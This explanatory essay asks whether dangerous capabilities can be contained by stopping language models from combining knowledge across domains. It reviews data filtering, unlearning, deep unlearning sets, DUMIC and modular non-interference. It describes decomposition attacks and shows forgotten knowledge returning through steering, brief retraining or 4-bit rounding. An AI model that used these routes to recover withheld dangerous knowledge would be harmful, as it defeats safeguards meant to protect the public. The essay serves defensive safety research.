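# Can dangerous capabilities be contained by stopping AI models from combining knowledge across domains?

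## What it would mean to stop a model from combining knowledge

A large language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how text continues. In the process it learns many subjects, such as virology, Lisp code and train timetables, and it can use them together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey on which more than 100 experts advised, gives the example of a model that draws on geography, transport and cuisine to write an itinerary for a user's trip. Much of what people want from these systems involves combining subjects in this way.

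Some of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Developers have mostly tried to find and remove the harmful piece. This approach is hard to apply when no single piece is harmful and the harm comes from combining them. One natural response is to leave the pieces in place and prevent the model from combining them, by building or training it in compartments, much as intelligence services keep most of their staff from seeing more than one part of an operation. It is not yet settled whether anyone can do this to a neural network, or what the drawbacks would be.

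*Knowledge composition* means joining two or more separate pieces of knowledge to reach a result that none of them contains. A *composition block* stops a model from joining those pieces but lets it keep each one. A *domain* is a body of training data on one subject.

### A surprise party

Suppose an office assistant runs on a language model that holds two facts: Ana's calendar shows that she is free only on Friday, and her friend has booked a restaurant table for twelve that day. Neither fact is much of a secret, but together they reveal a surprise party.

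*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents (models that act through software tools), uses "composition" for a disclosure that emerges only when someone combines two or more responses. It reserves "inference" for cases where an adversary can deduce something unseen from a single response.

Ana's friend could protect the secret in three ways, which discussions of AI safety often conflate. She could remove the booking from the model. She could put the booking behind a switch, so that only restaurant staff get a version of the model that can answer questions about tables. Or she could use a composition block, which leaves both facts in place for everybody but stops the model from combining them.

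| Question to the assistant | Booking removed | Booking behind a switch | Composition block |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is Ana free? | Friday | Friday | Friday |
| Who has the big table on Friday? | No answer for anyone | Ana's friend, for restaurant staff only | Ana's friend |
| Is someone planning a party for Ana? | No answer | No answer, except perhaps for restaurant staff | No answer |

The arrangements differ in the middle row. A composition block restricts honest users the least, since they keep access to both facts. It is also the hardest to build, because it has to act on a relation between pieces of knowledge, and there may be no document about that relation. Removal and switching each act on a piece of knowledge, and engineers can identify the documents that teach it.

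Blocking a model from combining knowledge is also different from teaching it to withhold the result. A model that has worked out the party but learned not to mention it has already combined the facts, and a cleverly worded question may get it to reveal the answer.

Even with a perfect block, the user could still ask the first two questions and combine the answers themselves. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes a deliberate version of this, called a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a request that a model would refuse into mundane questions that it will answer. A composition block can therefore withhold only the model's own skill at combining information. This is of some use when the information is hard to combine, but of very little use when combining it is as easy as in the example of Ana's party.

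Most published methods pursue removal or switching. The reasons have a lot to do with how a network stores what it learns.

### How a model stores and joins what it learns

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its *parameters*, also called weights, are the numbers (often billions of them) that fix how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. During training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability p to the token, a word or fragment of a word, that in fact comes next. The *training loss* is −log p. It is close to zero when the network gave the true token a high probability, and large when it did not. The *gradient* lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training program then nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss:

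new value = old value − (step size × gradient)

Training adjusts a model's parameters over an enormous number of examples. The rule for adjusting them doesn't sort them by subject, so a page about viruses and a page about soup may well change the same parameters.

Developers call this long first stage pre-training. *Fine-tuning* trains the resulting model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, using much the same rule.

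Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an *attention* part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), which works within one position and often does the recalling of facts. What ties them together is a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write it out. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after n layers is

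hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ stands for the input text, and a and m are what the attention part and the MLP of each layer contribute.

The plus signs matter for composition because each part of the network reads the total so far and adds its own output to it. If one layer contributes something like "Ana, Friday" and another contributes "table for twelve, Friday", the layers above receive both, with no tag showing which domain either came from. Attention can fetch the two from different places in the text, and the MLP layers then combine them, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

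In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic observed the model Claude 3.5 Haiku combining facts in this way. They gave it a sentence to finish about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The model could have memorized that sentence, so they looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that match a recognizable concept, and found "Texas" active between the question and the answer. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", the answer changed to Sacramento.

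This is good evidence that the model joined two facts without writing anything down, which researchers call *latent reasoning*. But the evidence comes from selected cases, and the tracing method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The team also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas, so blocking the two-step route might leave the shortcut open.

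### Removing a piece, or switching it off

*Data filtering*, the most direct kind of removal, leaves a domain's documents out of training so that they never affect the model's parameters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for text on dual-use biology. It flags any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which came to about 8% of the pre-training documents. The stricter version removes every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier checks the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restores those it classifies as harmless.

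*Unlearning* starts later, with a model that has already learned the material. The researcher assembles a *forget set*, on which the model should do badly afterwards, and a *retain set*, on which it should do as well as before. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs the training rule in reverse on the forget set so that the loss goes up. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, note that this tends to wreck unrelated knowledge too. A common remedy is to train on both sets at once, which in simplified form means minimizing

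(loss on the retain set) − λ × (loss on the forget set)

where λ sets how hard to push.

The remedy is limited because the two sets often depend on the same weights. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hazardous and benign tasks in a science share vocabulary and patterns of reasoning, so changes aimed at one damage the other. This overlap is usually called *entanglement*.

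Unlearning may also leave the knowledge in the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the word "unlearning", argues that a method must remove the forget set's influence on the model, not just stop the model from answering. Even recent methods fall short of that standard. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares several of them after each had reduced the model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge to about 40%. Under every method, performance rose again when the experimenters steered the model's internal activity strongly enough or briefly retrained it on the domain. With the paper's own method, LOCUS, performance generally recovered more slowly under the stronger interventions, and the paper claims only that LOCUS resists recovery.

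Switching depends on *ablation*, which means zeroing or disabling part of a network. Researchers use ablation to learn what a part does by seeing what stops working without it. It can also control access to a domain's knowledge if that knowledge sits in a separate, identified set of parameters, called a *module*. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train networks with such modules. Ablating a module leaves a model close to one that never saw the domain's data.

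Wybitul had earlier proposed a similar arrangement on paper. When a question activates the virology module, an outside program checks the user's credentials and halts the answer if they are missing. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into parts that are all essential for harmless work. The provider must then either lock one of those parts, which denies it to every unverified user with an honest purpose, or leave the harmful result within reach. This is the case in which a composition block would be worth having.

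### The argument that harmless pieces recombine

In their 2025 paper on unlearning, Barez and colleagues argue that this kind of difficulty is fundamental, because capabilities differ from knowledge. They use "knowledge" to mean something typically local, such as a specific fact or pattern. A capability arises when many pieces of knowledge interact, possibly across domains, so it is spread much more widely through the model's parameters. Unlearning works from examples that someone can put in a forget set. Removing that knowledge leaves the other knowledge the capability draws on, along with the model's general skill at combining it. The capability may then re-form from pieces that each look harmless.

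The same is true of Ana's party. If we delete the booking, the assistant may still have a florist's order for delivery to the restaurant on Friday and a message asking eleven colleagues to keep that evening free. Combining these is enough to reveal the secret without the booking.

Barez and colleagues present recombination as an open problem. They report no experiment in which a model lost one piece of knowledge and rebuilt a capability from the rest, and when they make the argument, they call preventing such recombination "a critical challenge". In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that recombination is an inherent limitation that unlearning cannot fully address. The argument alone does not easily support this claim, because it shows only that the component knowledge remains after unlearning. Whether a model then puts that knowledge together depends on how good it is at combining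 what it knows, which has to be measured.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) tests models on chains of linked facts. On two-step chains, every model succeeded every time when the prompt supplied the facts, but only 37% to 64% of the time when the model had to recall them from its parameters. On chains of four steps or more, success from memory fell to 12% or less. So a model can know every fact in a chain and still fail to combine them. It would be rash to rely on this failure as a safeguard, because nobody designed it and it shrinks a great deal when the prompt supplies the facts.

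### Inside the network and in the text

That contrast suggests that knowledge from different domains can combine in two places. One is inside the network, where contributions from each domain are added to the same residual stream. The other is the text the model reads and writes, which consists of the user's prompt, documents retrieved by a search tool, and the model's own output.

Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Within a single pass, information travels only upward through the layers, so a result that appears near the top comes too late for the lower layers to use. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such a result can return to the lower layers only through the written chain. The model writes the result as a token, then reads that token at the start of the next pass.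 A model that writes T tokens therefore makes T passes over its information instead of one, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) sets out.

An assistant could have one module for calendars and another for restaurant bookings, with no way for information to pass directly between them. The calendar module helps write a line saying that Ana is free only on Friday, and the bookings module helps write the next line, about the table for twelve. Both facts are then in the text, where the shared parts of the network can read them and use them to infer that there is a secret party, even though the modules are still separate.

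Text from outside the model gets around a restriction just as easily. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which had never learned the dual-use biology, could still use it when it was in the prompt.

Some defences try to stop the combining itself, but they work on text that passes between separate agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies groups of agents that each hold part of a person's data, so that answers that are harmless individually can together reveal something private. In one defence, an agent reasons about what the questioner may be piecing together before it replies. This reduced leaks but made the agents considerably worse at handling ordinary requests. In the other, the agents consult one another and decide jointly what to release, which balanced privacy and usefulness better. Both defences require different agents to hold the pieces, so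 that each can withhold an answer. A single transformer has no such checkpoint between its calendar facts and its restaurant facts, so a designer would have to build one into the parameters or the training.

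## Formal results on deducing a removed fact from those that remain

If someone deletes the restaurant booking from the office assistant, the florist's order and the message to her colleagues can still reveal Ana's party. In 2024 a group of researchers formally defined the problem of how much must be deleted before a secret like this can no longer be deduced, and called it *deep unlearning*. Their setting is far tidier than real expertise, but it allows one to calculate that amount.

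### Facts, rules and closure

The researchers write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, so "Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross" becomes (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross). Let K be the set of facts that a model knows, and let R be a set of rules, each of which derives one fact from certain others.

The *deductive closure* of K under R, written Ω(K, R), contains everything one can derive from K by applying the rules in R, adding the results to the known facts, and repeating until nothing new appears.

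Now suppose we want a model to forget a target fact k, and the unlearning method in fact makes it forget a set of facts U. The facts that remain are K \ U. *Superficial unlearning* only requires that k is in U. Deep unlearning requires that nobody can deduce k from what remains:

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

A set U that meets this condition is a *deep unlearning set*. It is *minimal* if restoring any one of its facts would make the target deducible again.

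### Camila, Xavier and Wyatt

Camila Flores and Xavier Ross are married and have a child, Wyatt Ross. The target fact is that Wyatt is Camila's child, and the model contains five facts about the family.

| Short name | Triplet |
|---|---|
| Target | (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) |
| Marriage | (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) |
| Xavier's child | (Xavier Ross, child, Wyatt Ross) |
| Mother | (Wyatt Ross, mother, Camila Flores) |
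| Father | (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross) |

Three rules are enough to show the difficulty. (The marriage rule is wrong about stepchildren, so assume there are none.)

- Marriage rule: if x's husband is y, and y's child is z, then x's child is z.
- Mother rule: if z's mother is x, then x's child is z.
- Father rule: if z's father is y, then y's child is z.

Deleting the target fact alone achieves nothing, because we can deduce it again from the mother fact using the mother rule. If we delete the mother fact too, we can still deduce the target by applying the marriage rule to the facts about the marriage and Xavier's child. This is a small example of knowledge composition, because we can't learn anything about Camila's children from either of those two facts alone.

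At this point there is a choice. We can delete the marriage, which leaves the marriage rule with nothing to work on, and stop at three deletions. Or we can keep the marriage and delete Xavier's child. But the father rule rebuilds that fact from the father fact, which therefore has to go as well, for a total of four deletions. There are two minimal deep unlearning sets:

- {target, mother, marriage}
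- {target, mother, Xavier's child, father}

Both are minimal, although one is larger, because neither contains a fact we could safely put back.

Finding a minimal set of facts to remove is easy. One method starts with any set that works and tries restoring its facts one at a time, leaving each one restored if the target still can't be deduced. Finding the best minimal set is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm can do it for every case without its running time growing extremely fast as the cases get larger.

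Suppose many different pairs of facts each imply the target. We can represent every fact as a dot and draw a line between any two facts that together imply the target. To block every deduction, we must remove at least one fact from each connected pair. Finding the smallest set of facts that does this is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Even listing all the minimal sets can be impractical. With n pairs that share no facts, there are 2ⁿ minimal sets, because we can remove either fact from each pair.

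### Scoring a method

Because a target can have several minimal sets, the researchers compare what a model forgot with whichever set it matches best. Writing M for a minimal set and |M| for the number of facts in it,

recall = the largest value, over all minimal sets M, of |U ∩ M| / |M|

Accuracy then measures the collateral damage. If M* is the best-matching set,

accuracy = (facts outside M* that the model still knows) / (all facts outside M*)

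Suppose the model stores the five family facts and eight others about jobs and birthplaces, thirteen in all. An unlearning method removes the target, the mother fact, and two of the birthplaces. This removes two of the three facts in the three-fact set and two of the four in the four-fact set, so recall is the higher fraction, 2/3. The model retains eight of the ten facts outside the three-fact set, so accuracy is 0.8.

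A recall of 2/3 does not keep the target fact secret, because the facts about the marriage and Xavier's child both remain, and the target can be deduced from them. The target can also be deduced at any other recall below 1, because preventing the deduction would require forgetting a whole minimal set, which would make recall exactly 1.

### What happened when researchers tried it

The researchers built a dataset called EDU-RELAT (later Eval-DU) with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules. They fine-tuned four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters until the models memorized the facts. Then they tried to remove 55 target facts one at a time, with five facts for each of eleven kinds of family relationship.

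The researchers tested gradient ascent and three other unlearning methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the target less probable than it was in the original model while limiting how far the model drifts. The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights. "Who's Harry Potter" makes a similar subtraction in the output probabilities. Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it forgets, so the researchers could increase it until recall reached 0.8 and then measure the remaining accuracy.

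| Accuracy once recall reaches 0.8 | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Every combination lost more than 20% of the facts it should have kept, for the sake of a single target. When the researchers instead held accuracy at 0.8 or better, the best average recall was 0.75. And 0.8 is a lenient bar, given that any recall short of 1 leaves the target deducible. (Exact recall is too expensive to compute, so they used an approximate search for minimal sets, which may miss the set that a model came closest to forgetting. That could make the recall figures somewhat too low.)

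Gradient ascent achieved superficial unlearning, the removal of the target fact alone, without much other loss. Removing the supporting facts as well caused more damage, mostly to facts closely related to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. This pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove a hazardous result from a science while leaving the rest of that science intact.

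Still, the experiment combines the difficulty of identifying which supporting facts to remove with the difficulty of removing them. The methods trained on the target fact alone, so they affected the supporting facts only by accident. They might do better with a list of those facts.

### Finding the supports and cutting them

Such a list is harder to make for a real model than for an invented family, because there is no record of which facts the model has learned, and its confidence varies from fact to fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) accounted for this variation by attaching a confidence score to each fact in a *knowledge graph*, a network in which entities are dots and relations are the lines between them. A strong language model then judged whether the remaining facts were enough to deduce the removed one.

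*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of test into a removal method, DUMIC. The paper's example is a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. The model can recover it from the remaining fact that Arthur is the father of both.

DUMIC prompts the model for people and things related to the target's subject, then repeats this for each of them to find chains of facts that lead to the object. It also collects entities that appear in the model's middle layers but not in its answers. DUMIC then uses another language model to check whether each chain supports the target, and discards chains containing a fact that the model doesn't reliably recall. Finally, it computes a *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every remaining chain, and adds these facts to the forget set.

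Computers can solve DUMIC's version of the problem quickly by finding a minimum cut, even though the general problem is NP-hard, because DUMIC considers only chains running from one entity to another through a graph. The general problem allows any combination of premises, including ones that form no chain.

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on two current open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. They used five unlearning methods and targeted 100 Harry Potter facts in each model. They scored how thoroughly the supporting chains broke, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success), treating each chain as only as strong as its weakest fact. They also sampled 30 nearby facts per target and counted how many answers stayed the same.

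Having a list did help. With one version of NPO on Qwen, deleting only the targets scored 0.56 and left 95% of nearby answers unchanged. Deleting every supporting fact raised the score to 0.95 but left only 61% of nearby answers unchanged. Deleting the minimum cut scored 0.88 and left 89% unchanged. On Gemma, deleting every supporting fact by gradient ascent scored a perfect 1.0, but the model no longer answered any of the nearby questions as before and scored zero on a reasoning test. The perfect score means little, because a model this damaged would pass any test of forgetting. With the minimum cut, the model remained usable but scored only 0.69.

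Even with a list, the cut is incomplete. Across the five methods, DUMIC scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on Qwen and between 0.49 and 0.70 on Gemma. Its average on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may find fewer of the supporting chains for the additional targets. The cut can leave intact any chain that the search misses. On Gemma, the search kept 1,376 chains after checking, compared with 2,794 from a reference graph that the team had built from the books.

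DUMIC assigns a higher penalty to deleting facts that the model has high confidence in. That is a sensible guess when the aim is to disturb the model as little as possible, but the penalty doesn't reflect how much people need the fact.

### Forgotten facts inside longer questions

Deep unlearning starts with a target fact and works backwards to the facts from which it could be deduced. Other researchers have worked in the opposite direction, testing whether a model can still use a supposedly forgotten fact to deduce something else. For example, a model may fail to name Tom Cruise's nationality but still correctly name the continent his country is on. In that case, the model has kept the fact and only stopped giving it as an answer.

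*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions in six logical forms. There are 500 questions of each form drawn from an existing set of encyclopedic facts, and a smaller collection about Harry Potter. Some questions follow a chain of facts. Others require the model to eliminate alternatives, apply a general rule to a case, or reason backwards from a consequence that did not occur. The team tried six unlearning methods on three models and measured the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed.

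The methods' effects depended heavily on the form of the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, the task vector method removed 64% of the accuracy on chains but only 35% on elimination questions and 28% on backward ones. A method that shifts attention away from key words even improved the model's performance on backward questions by 44%. Most earlier benchmarks ask mainly direct questions, and the newer ones that include multi-step questions rely mostly on chains. Testing only with chains would make some of these methods look much more effective than they are.

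I would not lean too hard on the backward questions, though.

One of the team's sample questions asks, in effect, what follows if every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and some X does not. Someone who has never heard of Dumbledore can deduce that X is not his student, so a correct answer to a question like this is not evidence that a model has kept a fact it was supposed to forget.

The recovery tests don't share this weakness. After applying gradient ascent to the same Llama model, Qian and colleagues rounded its weights to 4-bit precision, a common way of making a model cheaper to run. This restored 86% of the answers the model had lost on direct questions and 89% of those lost on multi-step ones. Unlearning often changes the weights so slightly that rounding removes the change.

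*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) reports a more hopeful result, using a benchmark built from two public knowledge graphs. The benchmark has 1,614 questions about forgotten facts, including paraphrases, questions that ask for the relation in reverse, and questions that take two or three steps to answer. Unlearning uses only the direct questions, so the model is never trained to fail the others. The facts it should retain are more than three links from the target fact in the graph, a distance meant to prevent the model from deducing the target from them.

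Their own method, NEDS, combines NPO on the target with ordinary training on up to ten neighbouring facts, which act as anchors. The scores below are for Llama-3-8B. A forgetting score of 1 means the model's answer shares no wording with the correct answer, while a score of 1 on retained facts means the model reproduces all of the correct answer's wording.

| | Before unlearning | NPO | NEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
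| Forgetting, direct questions | 0.07 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Forgetting, reversed questions | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Forgetting, multi-step questions | 0.11 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Retained facts | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

NEDS made the model fail almost completely at multi-step questions, with little effect on its knowledge of distant facts. But answering these questions requires the forgotten fact, so a model that has truly lost it ought to fail them. Those failures don't establish that the target can't be deduced from the neighbouring facts, which NEDS deliberately preserves. The reversed questions come closer to testing this, and the forgetting was less complete on them.

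Dahal and colleagues also acknowledge that GONE leaves out cross-domain reasoning. EDU-RELAT's family trees and the Harry Potter facts each cover a single subject. None of these results directly measures what happens when the two parts of a dangerous finding come from different fields.

### Beyond triplets and rules

A guarantee of deep unlearning holds only for the facts and rules that someone wrote down. Suppose the engineers had forgotten to list the marriage rule. They would delete the target and the mother fact, compute the closure, and correctly conclude that the target was not in it. But anyone who knew the marriage rule could still deduce the target. Adding rules never shrinks the closure, so any overlooked rule might make the target deducible again. We can list the rules for family relationships with some confidence, but some of the rules that matter in a science may still be undiscovered.

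The set of facts can also grow. If the engineers delete the marriage, a user can mention it in a prompt or a search tool can retrieve it. The deduction then works again, as it did for the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

Much expertise also doesn't take the form of triplets, and there is no obvious minimum cut for a skill. A good cook can tell by feel when dough is ready, and can rescue a sauce without being able to state a rule for doing so. Barez and colleagues had such skills in mind when they distinguished capabilities from knowledge.

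These gaps suggest that the formal model understates how hard it is to remove what people worry about. But it may also overstate the danger, because it counts a target as exposed whenever a perfect reasoner could deduce it, and the models tested in *ImplicitHop* were far from perfect. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network carries out such deductions internally.

The most important limitation for containment is that deep unlearning works only by deleting facts. To hide Camila's child, it has to delete her marriage or Xavier's fatherhood, although neither is secret. In a dual-use science, the deleted facts could well be ordinary textbook knowledge that thousands of students need.

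A composition block would leave those facts in K and act on the rules. It couldn't delete the marriage rule, because the model would then be unable to work out any married woman's children from her husband's. It would have to stop the rule from applying to Camila, Xavier and Wyatt while letting it apply to everybody else. That exception is easy to write into a logic program, where each use of a rule is a separate, visible step. The unlearning methods tested here don't offer that control, because they change how strongly a model holds particular facts and preserve as much as they can of its general ability to join facts.

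## Formal guarantees from giving each domain its own module

Unlearning starts with a network that has already mixed domains together. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can instead give each domain its own parameters, then try to prove which data could have affected a given answer.

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, did this for language models. Information flow control is the part of computer security that deals with where information may travel in a system. Their main example is a company that wants to train a coding assistant on its own code, although most of its engineers are allowed to read only some of the repositories. An assistant trained on all the code could reveal some of it to engineers who aren't allowed to see it, while one trained only on code that everyone is allowed to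 read would make worse suggestions.

### Non-interference

Tiwari and colleagues divide the training data D into *security domains*, d₁ to dₘ. In the coding example, each repository is a domain. Every user has an *access policy* a, which lists the domains whose data is allowed to affect the answers that user receives. The model receives this policy along with the user's question x.

The guarantee is *non-interference*, a property that Goguen and Meseguer defined for computer systems in 1982. To state it for a language model, take two training sets, D and D′, that agree on every permitted domain but may differ anywhere else:

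D =ₐ D′ means that dⱼ = d′ⱼ for every j in a

Now write M_D(a, x) for the output of the model trained on D. Non-interference requires that

if D =ₐ D′, then M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every question x

"Output" here means the whole probability distribution over possible answers, so even a slight change in the odds of one word would break the guarantee.

Suppose the office assistant has one domain for calendars and another for restaurant bookings, and a colleague called Ben may use only the calendars. We train one copy of the assistant on the real bookings and a second on bookings in which the table for twelve is on Tuesday. Both copies must give Ben exactly the same probabilities, whatever he asks. Meeting this requirement, unlike training a model to refuse, guarantees that no clever wording will get the bookings out, because Ben's answers would have been the same whatever the bookings were.

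Testing a model with sample questions cannot establish non-interference, because the property covers every question and every possible replacement for the forbidden data. It has to follow from the way the model is built. The exact definition also matters. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues found in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems* that formally verified systems use different versions of non-interference, which makes it harder to tell what each proof implies for security.

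One way to guarantee containment is to train a separate model for every access policy. But m domains allow up to 2ᵐ policies, so 50 domains could require more than a quadrillion models.

### Modules, gate and aggregation

Tiwari and colleagues train only one module per domain, which they call an expert. They start with a model pre-trained on public data and freeze it. For each domain they then insert an adapter, a small block of extra layers placed before the MLP in every transformer layer, and train it on that domain's data alone. The bookings can therefore change only the bookings module. (Training the modules jointly with a shared core, as some later designs do, gives up this simple argument.)

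When a question arrives, a *gate* chooses the few permitted modules that look most relevant, three by default. If the user names the domain they are working in, the gate looks up how well each permitted module predicted sample text from that domain. Otherwise it turns the opening of the user's text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares this with a vector for each permitted domain. It also favours domains with more training data, whose modules tend to be better trained:

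score = similarity + λ × (the domain's share of the training examples in all permitted domains)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The word "permitted" is essential in this formula. If the share were a fraction of all the training data, adding a thousand new bookings would change the scores of the modules that Ben may use, and so might change his answers.

The last step is *aggregation*, which combines the chosen modules to produce one answer. The better-performing method runs each module separately and averages their predictions, giving more weight to modules that better predicted the text so far. If the calendar module gave that text three times the probability that the bookings module did, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4. If they then give the next word "Friday" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the combined probability is 0.7. The alternative method averages the modules' parameters and runs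 the single merged network, which takes less computation.

### Why an ordinary router breaks the guarantee

This design resembles a *mixture of experts*, a network in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. In an ordinary mixture of experts, the router learns from all the training data, which is enough to violate non-interference.

Suppose such a router learned partly from the restaurant bookings. We can switch off the bookings module for Ben, but the router still uses what it learned from the bookings when it chooses among the remaining modules. If the bookings had been different, it might have chosen another module or weighted the same ones differently, and Ben's answer would have changed. This leak may be too small for Ben to exploit, but the definition doesn't allow any leak.

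This mistake is easy to make, and Tiwari and colleagues appear to make it in the faster gate they offer for very large numbers of domains. The gate sorts the domains into clusters of similar ones, then searches only the closest cluster. They compute the centre of each cluster from permitted domains alone, and conclude that the gate is secure. But they form the clusters beforehand using every domain, so a change in a forbidden domain could move a permitted one into another cluster and change which modules the gate picks for Ben. That seems to violate their own definition. Their slower gate doesn't have the problem, because it compares the text with each permitted domain directly.

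A more recent design checks authorization before the router chooses experts. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) froze two existing mixture-of-experts models and added a pool of private experts to two layers of each. The system sets the score of every expert the user may not use to minus infinity, so the router can't select it. They tested one of the models in 64 attack scenarios, which included users impersonating administrators and requests with missing credentials. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the system should have denied access.

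This shows only which parameters took part in an answer, and Huang and Singh say that the public model may have the same ability anyway. Non-interference has a similar limit. If a public web page mentions the table for twelve, Ben's assistant can learn about it there and tell him, without any influence from the bookings domain.

### Accuracy and running time

Tiwari and colleagues measured accuracy by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average training loss per token, so lower is better. They tested GPT-2, now a very old model, on comments from 50 Reddit forums, treating each forum as a domain. Compared with the public model alone, perplexity was 11.5% lower on average when the user had access to one forum and about 38% lower with access to all 50. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the comments, with no access control, cut it by 48%. On 79 code repositories, with the OPT model, the modules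 cut perplexity by 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, compared with roughly 75% for ordinary fine-tuning. Providing the guarantee meant losing some of the possible improvement, but well over half of it remained.

In the slowest case, the delay was 1.9%, with 500 tokens taking 10.6 seconds to generate instead of 10.4. That figure assumes that three processors run the three chosen modules at the same time, so the system needs about three times the hardware. Merging the parameters avoids the need for extra hardware, but on the Reddit comments it reduced perplexity by at most 29%, compared with 38% for averaging the predictions.

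Another result is less encouraging for containment. The model was tested on text from a forum or repository whose own module was switched off. With few other modules available, it did much worse than with the right one, but with many available, the largest improvement was only 8% lower for Reddit and 4% lower for Python code. Related modules had almost made up for the missing one. This helps the company, whose engineers get useful suggestions without seeing forbidden code. But for someone trying to withhold an ability, it means that non-interference can hold perfectly while much of the ability comes back from neighbouring domains. Perplexity on forum comments is a crude measure, though, and doesn't show whether a specialist fact would come back in the same way.

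### Allowing a small leak

Strict non-interference stops a model from getting any help at all from forbidden domains. Tiwari and colleagues also define a relaxed version, ε-non-interference, in which forbidden data may change the probability of any set of answers by a limited factor. If P is the probability under D and P′ the probability under D′, then

e^(−ε) ≤ P / P′ ≤ e^ε

Setting ε = 0 gives the strict version again. With ε = 0.1, replacing the forbidden data could raise an answer's probability from 10% to at most about 11%. The idea comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result.

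They leave the design of such a system to future work. It would also need a limit on the number of questions, because each question multiplies the bound by e^ε. After 100 questions at ε = 0.1, the bound is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. A bound this loose may be acceptable for a company's old code, but less so for knowledge that someone has strong reasons to extract.

### Two permitted domains

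These guarantees don't stop a model from combining knowledge across domains that the user may see. Suppose Ana's policy permits both calendars and bookings. Any two training sets that we compare for her must then agree on both domains, so they contain the same calendars and the same booking for a table for twelve. The model can combine the calendars with the booking, tell her about the party, and still satisfy non-interference.

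We could adapt the definition to make a composition block. For each question, the system would have to satisfy non-interference either for Ana's policy without the calendars or for her policy without the bookings. This choice would have to depend only on the question and public information, since a choice based on the private data would leak information about it, as a learned router does. The modular design could implement this easily with a gate that never activates both modules for the same answer.

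The block also makes every legitimate task that needs both domains fail. If Ana asks the assistant to book a table on an evening when she is free, it has to look at her calendar and at the restaurant's bookings. This is an ordinary request for an office assistant, but the block stops it just as it stops a question about the party. An ideal composition block would prevent one conclusion without preventing every other combined use of the two domains.

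With smaller domains, the ban would block fewer useful combinations. We could put the table for twelve in its own domain and let Ana combine her calendar with all the other bookings. But then someone has to know in advance that the table for twelve is sensitive. Tiwari and colleagues ran their timing tests with 10,000 domains, which form about 50 million pairs to check, and some harmful conclusions may need three or more pieces of information.

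The choice of aggregation method also affects composition, although Tiwari and colleagues didn't test for it. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so if neither the calendar module nor the bookings module gives the word "party" a high probability, averaging their predictions won't make it likely. Within a single prediction step, this prevents information found only in one module from being combined with information found only in the other. Merging the modules' parameters doesn't prevent this, because both modules then contribute to the same residual stream, where later layers can combine their contributions.

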